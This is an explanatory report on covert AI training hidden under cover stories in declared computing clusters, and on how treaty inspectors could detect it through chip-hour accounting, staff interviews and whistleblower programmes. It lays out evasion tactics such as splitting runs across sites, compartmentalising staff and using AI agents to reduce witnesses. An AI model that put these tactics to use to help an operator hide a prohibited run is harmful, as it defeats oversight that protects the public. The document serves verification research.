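# Cover stories for covert AI training in dual-use computing clusters

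## What a cover story for AI training has to explain

A cover story for AI training is a legitimate purpose that an operator gives for a computing cluster to hide that the cluster also trains a prohibited AI model. The operator, usually a company or a state agency, runs the machines and makes claims about them. The inspector, who might work for a rival government, an international body or a domestic regulator, checks those claims. Cover stories would be a problem under any agreement that limits the training of advanced AI models but lets people keep using the computers that could train them. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have written drafts and engineers have begun to build tools for checking compliance.

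An AI model of the relevant kind is a very large collection of learned numbers, its weights. Training is the process that sets them. The computer runs the model over a batch of data, measures the error in what comes out, calculates how a small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes the changes and moves on to the next batch, for weeks or months on end. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs, such as answers to users' questions, and it leaves the weights alone. (The line has blurred somewhat: in reinforcement learning a model learns from scores on its own outputs, called rollouts, and producing a rollout is inference.)

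In both cases, nearly all the work is multiplying and adding decimal numbers. One such operation is a FLOP, and a training run is usually measured by the total FLOP it uses. Accelerators are chips that specialise in this arithmetic, such as Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, including the well-known H100. A cluster is a set of accelerators on a shared network. Training a frontier model, meaning one near the best of its time, takes thousands of accelerators or more.

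The same accelerators can often train a model one month and serve it to customers the next. Hardware that can do its declared work and also train large models is dual-use compute. Because of this overlap, an inspector who finds a building full of chips learns little about what they are used for.

### Declared clusters and hidden ones

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants AI development halted until it is safe, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, but existing models could keep running. Most of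 the world's accelerators would therefore be in known buildings, doing permitted inference, and the first task in monitoring them would be to distinguish that inference from the training of new models.

It is tempting to think of enforcement mainly as a search for secret data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, show why a search would not be enough. Their scheme starts with declarations: owners and users of large clusters formally state what they have and what they run on it. A violation can then take four forms:

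- The operator declares one kind of work and the machines do another.
- The operator declares the work honestly, and the work breaks the rules.
- The operator uses a declared cluster for work that appears in no declaration.
- The operator has a cluster that appears in no declaration.

If the inspector can rule out all four, no large violation took place. Small violations of several kinds could still add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting each limit with a margin. They also point out that a rational cheat will pick the route that is least likely to be detected, so the regime is about as strong as its weakest check.

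*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through their narrow supply chain because secret data centres may be hard to spot. If that works, a state that wants to cheat will have few accelerators outside the buildings it has already declared. It would then most naturally hide a training run in a cluster that the inspector knows about and may have visited, so it would need a cover story for what the cluster is doing.

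Inside a declared cluster the operator can treat the secret work in two ways, and they leave different evidence. One is to omit it from the accounts, which leaves chips that drew power and, on paper, did nothing. The other is to enter it under a false name, say as inference for customers. The accounts then add up, and the inspector has to find out whether the recorded inference ever happened. Scher and Thiergart's approach covers both. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, the inspector tests whether the entries are true, and the operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. (A chip-hour is one accelerator in use or available for one hour.)

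Baker and colleagues favor counting chip-hours over metering electricity, which is easier to meter but has too many other uses. They also say that algorithms and stored data take up too little physical space to track. Studying the AI products a company sells wouldn't help much either, because a model trained in secret never has to go on sale.

### Three stories and the facts they have to fit

Three purposes are ordinary enough to justify a very large cluster: an inference service, commercial cloud rental and scientific computing.

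An inference service is the cover story closest to the truth, because it uses the same kind of chip as training, runs much of the same software and handles the same sort of model. But somebody must be receiving the answers. A public service has users, invoices and traffic that an inspector can compare with the number of chips. The comparison is harder if the operator names itself as the main customer, for example because its own research staff run thousands of AI agents. Such internal use is plausible and produces no invoices.

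An operator that uses cloud rental as its cover story claims to supply machines and to know little about what customers do on them. Sometimes this will be true, and the customer will be the one breaking the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to report violations, to help establish who is to blame. A provider is likely to notice a violation on its own machines before an international inspector does, so its silence is some reason to suspect complicity. The inspector's main questions are whether the customers exist independently of the operator, whether they pay, and what they need so much computing for.

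Scientific computing includes simulations of weather, materials, molecules and, in some countries, nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues list non-AI work as a separate item for inspectors to verify, and the methods for checking AI work do not necessarily work for a climate model. Secrecy is also easier to justify here, because a weapons laboratory has real reasons to turn visitors away.

Cover stories differ in how much a discovery of training would prove. If an operator has declared only inference, any sizeable training run contradicts the declaration. But cloud customers and scientists routinely train models for legitimate purposes, most of them small, and the draft from Scher and colleagues explicitly allows AI with narrow applications. If the cover story is cloud or scientific computing, an inspector who finds evidence of training therefore still has to establish how large the run was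 and what kind of model it produced.

Whichever purpose the operator names, it has to fit a set of facts that outsiders can at least partly observe.

| Observable fact | Inference service | Commercial cloud rental | Scientific computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought | Enough for the busiest hour, plus spares | Enough for signed and expected customers | Types that suit the simulations, many of which need high-precision arithmetic |
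| Network built | Fast links within each group of chips that holds a copy of the model; anything beyond that needs a reason | Fast links across large blocks, if customers pay for them | Fast links across the machine, if single simulations are that large |
| Power drawn | Changes that follow users' demand | The sum of many customers' habits | Changes that follow the queue of jobs |
| Jobs run | Long-lived processes that answer requests | Reservations that match contracts | Named projects with a budget of hours |
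| Customers served | Users and income, or an internal user with a need for that many answers | Real firms with a use for what they rent | Research groups with results to show |
| Data brought in | Finished models and users' requests | Whatever customers upload | Measurements and simulation inputs |
| People hired | Engineers who keep a service running | Sales, support and data-centre staff | Scientists and programmers in the declared field |

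An innocent operator will fail some of these tests. Companies buy chips ahead of demand, install better networks than they currently need and hire researchers for projects that are later cancelled. A single odd fact is therefore weak evidence. The evidence is stronger when several facts fit training better than the declared purpose, such as when a cluster declared for inference has too few users, a better network than inference needs and staff who know how to train models.

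### An example in numbers

Suppose an operator declares a cluster of 100,000 H100-class accelerators as an inference service, but only 80,000 of them run inference. The other 20,000 are secretly training a new model, which needs 10^26 FLOP. That is a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty and about 20 times Scher and colleagues' figure for gpt-oss-120B, an openly available model that OpenAI released in 2025.

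The example takes the peak speed of each chip as 10^15 FLOP per second, a round figure for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real runs fall well short of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The assumed utilisation here is 40%, which leaves 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. (For a cost estimate on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, using 8-bit arithmetic, Scher and colleagues assumed 50%.) Then:

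20,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^26 FLOP ÷ (8 × 10^18 FLOP per second) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

The run would take about 193 days at 30% utilisation and about 116 days at 50%. At 40%, it would use about 69 million of the 347 million chip-hours that the whole cluster offers during the run, so the operator would have to explain what a fifth of its cluster was doing for nearly five months.

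An inspector who could reliably account for 95% of the chip-hours would notice if a fifth were unexplained. A more patient operator could finish the same run in a year with about 8,000 chips, or 8% of the cluster, but fairly rough accounting could still detect that. Baker and colleagues aim their methods at roughly this scale, thousands of chips for several months, and warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may struggle to tell smaller violations from noise.

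The 20,000 secret chips would pass a limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours. A run of that size spread over a year would need only about 80 chips, less than a tenth of one percent of the cluster, and inspectors could not tell a gap that small from broken machines and rounding errors. Stricter limits therefore require more accurate accounts, and an inspection method that is adequate for one proposed treaty may be close to useless for another.

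An inspector's task might be harder than this example suggests, for two reasons. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the same 20,000 chips could train an equally capable model a year later in about 48 days. Scher and Thiergart also expect a covert run to be spread over several sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips at each. The discrepancy to be explained at each of four declared clusters could then be much smaller.

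### Where matters stand in late 2026

Governments are talking about AI risk, but their talks have so far produced nothing an inspector could check. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It covers model testing and communication about serious incidents, but includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have asked for more, including mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, but not a limit on training, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

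Some of the pressure for a limit comes from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that make it possible to verify a slowdown, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. IFP, an American think tank, has since recommended using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

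Proposals differ on what those measures should verify. Scher and colleagues want an outright ban above their limit. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, favour constraints on development that independent auditors can check, and Baker and colleagues designed their framework to serve many possible rules, including mandatory tests and halts for models that pose unmanageable risks. Under a ban, the operator's cover story has to deny that any large training run exists, whereas under a conditional limit the operator can admit to a permitted run and use it as a much better explanation for the staff, chips and data behind a larger, hidden one.

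Verification tools are only slightly further along than the politics. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. A year later, Baker and colleagues still expected a determined state to get around the technical methods until research had advanced substantially. Working prototypes now exist. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot system for recomputation, which reruns a sample of declared work to check whether it gives the recorded outputs. The pilot runs on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted out racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack, and the team publishes its negative findings as well. These experiments are useful but tiny compared with a cluster of 100,000 chips.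 In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, also conclude that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, since they require no new technology. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well these measures would work, because that depends on how many accomplices the operator needs, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

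## Which staff can be deceived, which cannot, and what each could tell an inspector

A member of staff would need three facts to recognise the hidden run in the 20,000-chip example: that the workload is training, how many chips it occupies and how long it has been running. Anyone who has all three can work out with simple arithmetic that the run is far above the draft treaty's limit. Most data-centre roles reveal one of these facts or none, so an operator might hope to run the cluster mostly with people who don't know its true use (unwitting staff) rather than people who do (witting staff).

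Some unwitting staff cannot detect covert training because nothing in their work distinguishes it from the declared purpose. Others handle evidence that could reveal it, but their duties give them little reason to examine that evidence. Whether staff can recognize the deception also depends on the cover story, because training contradicts a declaration of inference but is normal at a cloud provider.

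### What each job shows

Scheduler administrators maintain the job scheduler, the software that assigns submitted jobs to machines and records the resources each job used. Reliability engineers find out why jobs failed and get them running again.

| Role | What the job shows | What the story has to explain | Can an intelligent person go on believing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and cleaners | Doors, badges, visitors, working hours | Rooms they may not enter | Yes, indefinitely |
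| Power and cooling technicians | Electricity and heat, by hall or by rack | A load that hardly falls when users are asleep | Usually, since plenty of other work runs all night |
| Hardware technicians | Chip types, broken parts, the urgency of each repair | Why one dead chip matters so much in a service with thousands of others | Yes, if repair tickets give only a location and a part |
| Network engineers | Cabling and the traffic between machines | Heavy, regular traffic between groups of chips that should be serving users separately | Hard under an inference story, once they look; easy for cloud or science |
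| Storage administrators | What the machines read and write | Very large files that appear at regular intervals | Hard under an inference story, once they look; simulations also save their progress |
| Scheduler administrators | Each job's owner, size and duration | Thousands of chips that one owner holds for months | Yes, if they trust the label on the job |
| Reliability engineers | Logs, error messages, often the code | Almost everything about how the job runs | Not that it is inference; possibly that the training is permitted |
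| Finance and procurement | Purchases, contracts, bills, income | Costs without matching income | Yes, if the customer is in-house or the state |
| Sales and customer support | Customers, complaints, the capacity on offer | Chips that are never for sale | Yes |
| Data contractors | The examples they write or grade | Which model the examples are for | Yes; they know of some training, but not where or how large |
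| AI researchers | The model, its data, its results | Why the run is allowed | Not that it is anything but training; some might think it authorised |
| Executives | Budgets, allocation of chips, the declaration | Little, to whoever both allocates the chips and signs the declaration | Not those few; others may know no more than the sales staff |

Guards and cleaners see the same thing whether or not a cluster trains models, apart from an occasional locked room. Sales staff are nearly as easy to deceive, because they have no reason to doubt a claim that a fifth of the chips are for in-house use. The same explanation will satisfy finance staff who notice the missing income.

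The staff who could tell training from inference if they looked are mostly technical. A training run across thousands of chips is a single job. The chips work through each step together and exchange results, so one broken part can hold up all of them. In an inference service, copies of the model work separately, and when one fails the others take over its requests. A hardware technician might therefore notice that repairs are more urgent during training. A storage administrator might notice checkpoints, which are copies of a partly trained model saved so that the run can resume after a failure. An inference service loads a finished model and seldom needs to save one. But administrators mostly look at their systems when something is wrong, and the fix for a full disk doesn't depend on what is stored there.

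Reliability engineers, by contrast, cannot do their work without learning what the job is. *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts* (Liu, Wu and Thakore, 2026) describes what it takes to diagnose one common failure. NCCL is Nvidia's software for exchanging data between chips. If a few chips in a training job diverge from the rest, the others wait for them until a timer, the watchdog, aborts the job. The error message shows where the job got stuck, which is usually not where it went wrong. The engineer has to compare records from all the chips, find where they first differ, and then read the code that was running at that point. The cause could lie in the model, the training software, the loading of data or the saving of checkpoints. Nobody could do this for five months and still believe the job was a chatbot service. Even a job's log reveals a good deal. A tool in AMD's *Agentic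 Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* extracts the job's configuration from the log and projects the training progress.

Staff who know that a job is training may still not know that it is prohibited. If an agreement allows some large runs, the operator may have a real permit for one, and an engineer could mistakenly believe that the permit covers this job. The engineer would find out only by comparing the job with the declaration, which operators do not normally show to engineers.

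Some AI researchers could also be deceived. One who cleans data or tests a small component might believe the work is for a permitted model. But whoever plans the run knows its size, and researchers who test the resulting model would see abilities that a small run could not easily produce. Someone senior also has to divert the chips from other uses, and the same person or another has to approve a declaration that omits this.

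OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, by Baker and colleagues' count, and apparently leaves out the Microsoft staff who supported the infrastructure. That number is only a rough guide to how many people would knowingly take part in a covert training run. Some of the 287 could have done their work without learning the size of the run, and a secret project could do without the people who prepare a model for sale.

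### Who would know about which violation

Baker and colleagues drew up their own list of potential witnesses, sorted by violation. Shortened a little, it is as follows.

| Violation | Some of the staff who would have information |
|---|---|
| False declarations about AI development or deployment | Researchers and engineers on the declared work; officials who order or coordinate the violation; specialists who defeat the technical checks |
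| Undeclared use of a known cluster | Researchers and engineers on the secret work, or on permitted work that somebody alters to hide it; the officials; the specialists; staff who oversee or manage the cluster |
| An undeclared cluster | Researchers and engineers, officials and specialists, as above; construction, maintenance and security staff; suppliers; the people who design and set up the cluster; finance, procurement and legal staff |

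For undeclared use of a known cluster, the list includes the people who manage the cluster but leaves out those who built it, guard it or supplied it. A hidden cluster is itself the violation, so an electrician who wired it could expose the violation just by reporting that it exists. An electrician who wired a declared cluster could report only that it exists, which the inspector already knows.

Other writers also treat staff testimony mainly as a way to uncover hidden work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements by purpose, and lists whistleblower protection and interviews under the search for hidden facilities. Its measures for ensuring that a monitored facility complies include inspectors, cameras and controls on the chips, but no testimony from staff. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026)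 expects whistleblowers to be most useful against covert projects and prefers automated methods, such as AI review of code, for organisations that have declared themselves.

The division between staff who can be deceived and staff who cannot roughly identifies who would know of a violation, but it leaves out too many people who know a fact that doesn't fit the cover story. A cluster's designers know whether anyone ordered a network that can join 20,000 chips in one job, procurement staff know what reason they heard for it, and finance staff know which customers paid. Their evidence can matter even if they have never heard of any training. Guards and cleaners can add little beyond which rooms are closed to them and roughly how many people work there.

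The first row, on false declarations, also has a gap because it lists no cluster managers. An operator that enters the secret run in its accounts under a false name, instead of leaving it out, has made a false declaration, but the scheduler administrator and the storage administrator see the same chips and files under either method. Baker and colleagues describe their list only as "some employees", so these points add to it more than they correct it. They also say that staff unaware of a violation may know things that are inconsistent with the declaration, and they build part of their interview scheme on this.

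### Unwitting staff as witnesses

An inspector who asks "Is your employer secretly training an AI model?" will get a sincere no from every unwitting employee. It is more useful to ask people about facts within their own work and compare the answers with the declaration. At the cluster of 100,000 chips, for example:

- A salesperson can say how many chips were on offer to customers last quarter. If the answer is 80,000, the inspector asks who had the rest.
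- A scheduler administrator can name the largest and longest jobs and the owners of each.
- A storage administrator can say which machines write very large files, and how often.
- A hardware technician can say whether one broken chip ever stopped work on other machines.
- A network engineer can say which parts of the cluster exchange the most data.
- A reliability engineer can describe the last few failures that took more than a day to fix.

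The administrator can tell an inspector how many chips the job uses and how long it runs, and the storage and network staff can describe signs that the job is training. Possibly none of them has combined these three facts.

Deceived staff are especially useful witnesses because they don't know which answers would damage the cover story, so they have no reason to shade them. The operator could coach them on what to tell an inspector, but that would strongly suggest to them that there is something to hide and bring them closer to discovering the deception.

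Staff can be wrong without lying. A scheduler administrator who reports that a job belongs to a pharmaceutical company may only be repeating a label that somebody else typed in, so an inspector should trust what staff have measured or handled more than what they have heard. Answers can also conflict in an honest organisation, because people misremember dates and departments count chips differently. One mismatched answer therefore justifies checking the records, but not much more.

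The best evidence on whether an inspector could simply wait for people to come forward is *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), which studies whistleblower cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and roughly 80% of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 90% of all the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and hardly any had noticed only one fact that didn't fit.

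The sample is small and comes from lists of famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded, so it cannot show how often people with partial knowledge stay silent. Some may report and be ignored. Either way, an inspector who wants to hear from the storage administrator should ask rather than wait for a report.

Timing is another reason for inspectors to interview staff instead of waiting for them to come forward. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made a first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick by the standards of fraud, but the 20,000-chip run takes 145 days, so a report made within a year could still come after the run had ended. Half of the first reports went to somebody inside the organisation, and here such a report would warn the operator. Interviewing every relevant employee once every three months would reach each of them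 at least once during the run, while yearly interviews spread evenly over the year would reach only about 40%.

### How the interviews could work

The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit, as Scher notes. But it is hard to get candid answers from people whose employer, and perhaps whose government, is the suspect. Scher suggests that the employee's own country might oversee the interview, to guard against misconduct. That would protect the employee from a bullying inspector, but if that country is cheating, its representatives would be present while the employee answers. Scher and Thiergart want interviews held in neutral places, with guarantees of safety.

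Baker and colleagues have the most detailed design. They worry that ordinary secure messaging, including the anonymity network Tor, does not protect people who work under video surveillance or on computers that the employer has tampered with. They therefore want staff to come in person to a nearby office that the inspector has physically secured. The agreement would oblige the operator to send relevant staff there at regular intervals. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could pick out the person who had something to say.

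Inside the room, the employee reads the parts of the declaration about their own work, on a computer the operator has loaded, and says whether they are true. A representative of each side watches the room, but neither can see the screen, so the employee can read confidential details that the inspector may not see, and the operator cannot tell what the employee is checking. The inspector may take away only a hash, a short code calculated from the files. The hash would be different if the operator had shown its staff one declaration and the inspector another.

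This would help with the engineer who believes that a permit covers the secret run. That belief is much harder to keep once the engineer has read how many chips and days the permit allows.

An operator could send the wrong people. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector look up publications and social media profiles, test whether visitors know what their role requires, and check that the number of staff in each role is about normal. Impostors might also report the deception. Some companies are too large to send everybody (Amazon's cloud business has around 100,000 employees), so the inspector would concentrate on the relevant roles.

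To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree beforehand on what the inspector may ask. An employee could describe a violation in general terms and say where to look for evidence, but could not remove weights, data or code. The operator could ask its staff afterwards whether the inspector had pressed them for anything else, but this debriefing would also give it a good opportunity to frighten them.

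Staff would have reason to fear speaking out. In Beri and Baker's sample of 30 whistleblowers, employers or others retaliated against 57–67%, and four received death threats. The usual remedy is to offer whistleblowers anonymity, legal protection and money. Scher also suggests asylum for their families, and cites the American financial regulator, the SEC, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Beri and Baker think AI whistleblowers may need a larger share because they risk such lucrative careers.

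That model fits a company better than a state. If a government broke a treaty, there might be no fine to share, so the other parties would have to fund the rewards in advance. Rewards also attract false accusations, which is why Baker and colleagues would pay only after independent confirmation. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people, so someone would have to sort through a large number of tips.

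Scher also suggests a cheaper measure, in which five or more employees from different divisions sign statements that no prohibited work is going on, but expects it to fail against a very competent adversary. A cover story weakens it further, because five unwitting employees can sign in good faith. The statements would be stronger evidence if the inspector chose the signatories from the staff who are hardest to deceive, such as the engineer who answers for failed jobs and the executive who allocates chips.

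Lie detectors would add little, partly because an unwitting employee isn't lying. Polygraphs have no established record as screening tools, according to Scher, who would still accept a weak signal as a reason to investigate further. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend work on better lie detectors because of the potential for abuse.

### Compartments and loyalty

Baker and colleagues raise the main objection to all this themselves. A determined operator might divide the work so that very few people know its purpose, and choose those few for their loyalty. States have kept far bigger workforces ignorant of what they were building. The few who knew could all lie to an inspector, and perhaps no reward would be large enough to change their minds.

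The chance of a leak rises with the number of witting staff. Suppose there are *n* of them and each independently has a probability *p* of giving the secret away during the run, on purpose or by a slip in an interview. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, the chance of a leak is 92% with fifty people and 40% with ten. If careful selection lowers *p* to 1%, the chance is 39% with fifty people and 10% with ten. The values of *p* are invented, and people who watch one another are not independent, but the calculation shows that a small, loyal group could quite plausibly keep quiet for five months.

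Compartments and loyalty protect the secret in different ways, and it is hard to have enough of both. Compartments keep people from knowing the purpose of the work, but those people then answer the inspector truthfully about chips, files and failures. Loyalty keeps people quiet only if they know there is something to hide. To silence the storage administrator, the operator must either tell the administrator the secret, which raises *n*, or move the files to a system that a witting person runs, which requires more witting staff or gives the existing ones more work.

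Other checks also raise *n*. If the cluster has meters, cameras or network monitors, someone with rare skills has to falsify what they record. An inspector could talk to most hardware security researchers in the United States, since a specialist in the field told Baker and colleagues that there were perhaps 100 to 200, including graduate students.

Staff loyalty does not always help the operator, either. Scher and colleagues expect that some people inside a secret project would fear superintelligence themselves, and at least 87% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have acted at least partly for moral reasons. Scher proposes that national leaders publicly declare secret AI development a serious offence, even under orders. A loose precedent is the CIA director's 1973 order that all employees report any activities outside the agency's charter. Even if a cheating leader made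 such a declaration insincerely, it would give a loyal official a respectable reason to report.

If this reply is right, deception is harder, but a state might still manage it. Interviews seem most likely to succeed at a commercial company with ordinary hiring and staff turnover, and least likely at a closed military site where everyone has a clearance and expects to be told only part of what the site does.

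### When AI agents do the work

The argument so far has assumed that people do the engineering. During 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, took over a good part of it. About 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August, according to International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026), and the company says that AI leads 26% of its research and development. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reports that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work in mid-August for every day of human work. Before June, human work was still ahead. (An hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's, so these figures measure how much agents run and not how many people they replace.)

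The kind of work that agents take over matters more to a cover story than the amount. OpenAI found that its researchers' use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs had grown notably since January. Its researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for getting help from other teams, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. Every such request used to show a colleague what someone else was running, so there is one fewer potential witness when a researcher asks an agent instead.

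Agents are also taking over diagnosis, the work that forces a reliability engineer to learn what a job is. In the workflow that Liu and colleagues describe, an agent compares the records from all the chips, finds the point where they diverged and reads the code. A person confirms the cause and makes the repair. Kiro's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* describes an agent that diagnosed a fault in an inference service in the middle of the night in 13 minutes and 35 seconds. The engineer on call read the result and typed one sentence. The Decoder reported that Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic in April, which would have taken a person four years.

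None of this shows how small a crew could run a frontier training job, but the minimum must be falling. The roles most likely to be cut are reliability engineers and the administrators of networks, storage and schedulers, who either have to know that a job is training or could tell if they looked. Guards, cleaners and hardware technicians will be needed for as long as machines break and buildings need guarding, but they can tell an inspector the least. In the simple model above, cutting the number of witting people from fifty to ten would reduce a project's risk of exposure by more than half, and its unwitting staff would also have less to report.

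AI development still needs some people for now. OpenAI says that humans still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up a system, and that more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Baker and colleagues expect leaders, maintenance staff and overseers to stay even if engineers become fully replaceable. Scher is more pessimistic, arguing that once AI systems are good enough at research, only computing power would be necessary, so inspectors would have to rely much more on checks of the machines.

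Agents do produce written records of their instructions and actions, and an inspector could ask to see these or to have them searched automatically. Scher notes that close surveillance of an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than close surveillance of a person. However, the operator might disguise the work or withhold part of the record. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring AI agents doing engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. An operator could remove this behaviour from its models, but the person who removed it would then be a witness. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could rerun part of a model's training to check whether its developer had trained it not to help break treaties.

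AI agents can also weaken compartments. An assistant is most useful when it can read everything. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI company, told Fortune (2026) that with such assistants "compartmentalization goes out the window". He was talking about intelligence agencies, but a storage administrator whose assistant can search the whole cluster's logs could also quickly learn what the large files are. To prevent this, the operator would have to limit that access to staff who know about the covert training. Other staff could then tell an inspector which logs their assistants were not allowed to read.

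## How earlier secret projects misled their own staff

Governments and companies have run large projects in which much of the staff did not know what the work was for. Some of these workers later described what their managers had told them and, in a few cases, what made them stop believing it. None of the projects trained an AI model, and only one broke an arms-control agreement, but they offer evidence on whether technical staff are harder to deceive than guards or machine operators.

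### Work that people could do without knowing its purpose

At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Manhattan Project produced the uranium for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Its Y-12 plant had 1,152 calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate the lighter uranium 235, which a bomb needs, from the more common uranium 238. According to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls* (2023), about 10,000 young women operated them, and the project's administrators gave them no clue what they were working on. In a slightly different account from the Y-12 National Security Complex, the women heard that their product was "some sort of catalyst" and very important to the war effort.

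The cover story had very little to explain, because an operator's job was to watch a panel and adjust knobs to keep the output as high as possible. Only people with doctorates could run the comparable machines at Berkeley, but many of the Oak Ridge operators had just left high school, and they did better than the scientists. According to the National Park Service, this was because the scientists overthought their adjustments and tried to correct problems themselves, while the operators told a supervisor.

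Having operators at Y-12 leave faults to someone else probably helped to protect the secret too, because a person has to understand a machine to diagnose it. Hardware technicians who only replace parts in a cluster are in much the same position. An inspector who interviews them should also ask who takes over when a new part doesn't solve the problem.

Several of the women remembered colleagues who had suddenly disappeared from their jobs, often for being too inquisitive. Those who stayed learned the purpose of their work on 6 August 1945, when the bomb fell and the plant announced it. Since the government ended the secret, nobody knows how long the story would have lasted, or how many operators had privately guessed it was false. But even an employee who fully believes a cover story can tell an inspector about colleagues who left without explanation.

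### Experts who worked it out

Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation set up in the early 1970s, needed staff who could do more than turn knobs. Officially it made drugs and vaccines. Its former first deputy chief, Ken Alibek, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that its main function was to develop and produce biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had promised to give up when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The cover story was partly true. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, the staff was split roughly evenly between developing new weapons and working on cures and antidotes. Of all the cases here, this is the closest to a cluster in which 80,000 chips serve users and 20,000 are used for covert training.

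The organisation had to recruit good scientists, and it misled at least one of them about the job. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), the defence ministry offered the microbiologist Vladimir Pasechnik his own laboratory in 1974, with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists. The laboratory was supposed to do basic research and, nominally, to develop vaccines and protect crops. Pasechnik realised its real purpose only once it was running. In 1989 he became the first person from the programme to defect, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016).

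Scientists who knew they were working on weapons were misled about why the work was necessary. Zilinskas and a co-author interviewed former staff of the secret laboratories, all of whom had had to attend KGB briefings. There the KGB told them that the United States had an offensive biological weapons programme, so the Soviet Union needed one too. In fact, President Nixon had ordered an end to the American programme in 1969. Some of the scientists saw the briefings as a crude appeal to patriotism, but Zilinskas thinks military scientists may have believed them, since the state also controlled their other sources of information.

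An operator could similarly tell its AI researchers that the other side is already training in secret. Credible evidence that the other parties are complying might correct this belief, but showing staff the declaration would not.

At Biopreparat, access to the weapons programme required a special "F clearance", and even managers did not learn how the leadership made its decisions. Zilinskas says the programme was classified above nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal under international law. Even so, Biopreparat's scientists learned a fair amount about its origins and plans from military colleagues, who let information slip at work and while relaxing together. Inspectors can use such gossip to decide where to look, though it proves little.

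Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T in San Francisco, had no access to the secret project he exposed. In 2002 or so the company built Room 641A, which only people with clearance from the National Security Agency (NSA) could enter. Nobody seems to have bothered much with a cover story. According to EFF's *NSA Interviews AT&T Employees For A "Special Job" at AT&T*, a timeline entry based on Klein's sworn declaration, his manager simply told him that the agency was coming to interview a colleague. (EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, is a civil liberties group that later used Klein's evidence in court.)

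Klein could see the wiring. A fibre-optic cable does not leak its signal as a copper wire does, so copying the traffic requires diverting some of the light. AT&T had installed a "splitter" cabinet to do this. The MIT Press Reader's *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'* describes one set of cables running from the cabinet to the wider internet and another running into the locked room.

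In a statement in Wired News' *Whistle-Blower's Evidence, Uncut*, Klein said that the circuits did not need the cabinet, which weakened their signal, so its only use was to let a third party examine the data. The equipment list for the room included a device from Narus, a company that sold tools for analysing internet traffic. Another document listed the links to other companies' networks that ran through the splitter.

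AT&T could keep Klein out of the room, but it had to connect the room to a network that ordinary technicians maintained, and they needed written instructions. These included a 60-page wiring plan and a 44-page procedure for moving live circuits to the cabinet. Klein gave EFF over a hundred pages of authenticated diagrams and tables. A hidden part of a cluster would probably also share power, storage or a network with the rest, and the people who maintain those connections would need documents too. An inspector can ask for these documents and have an independent engineer check them for anything the declared service doesn't need.

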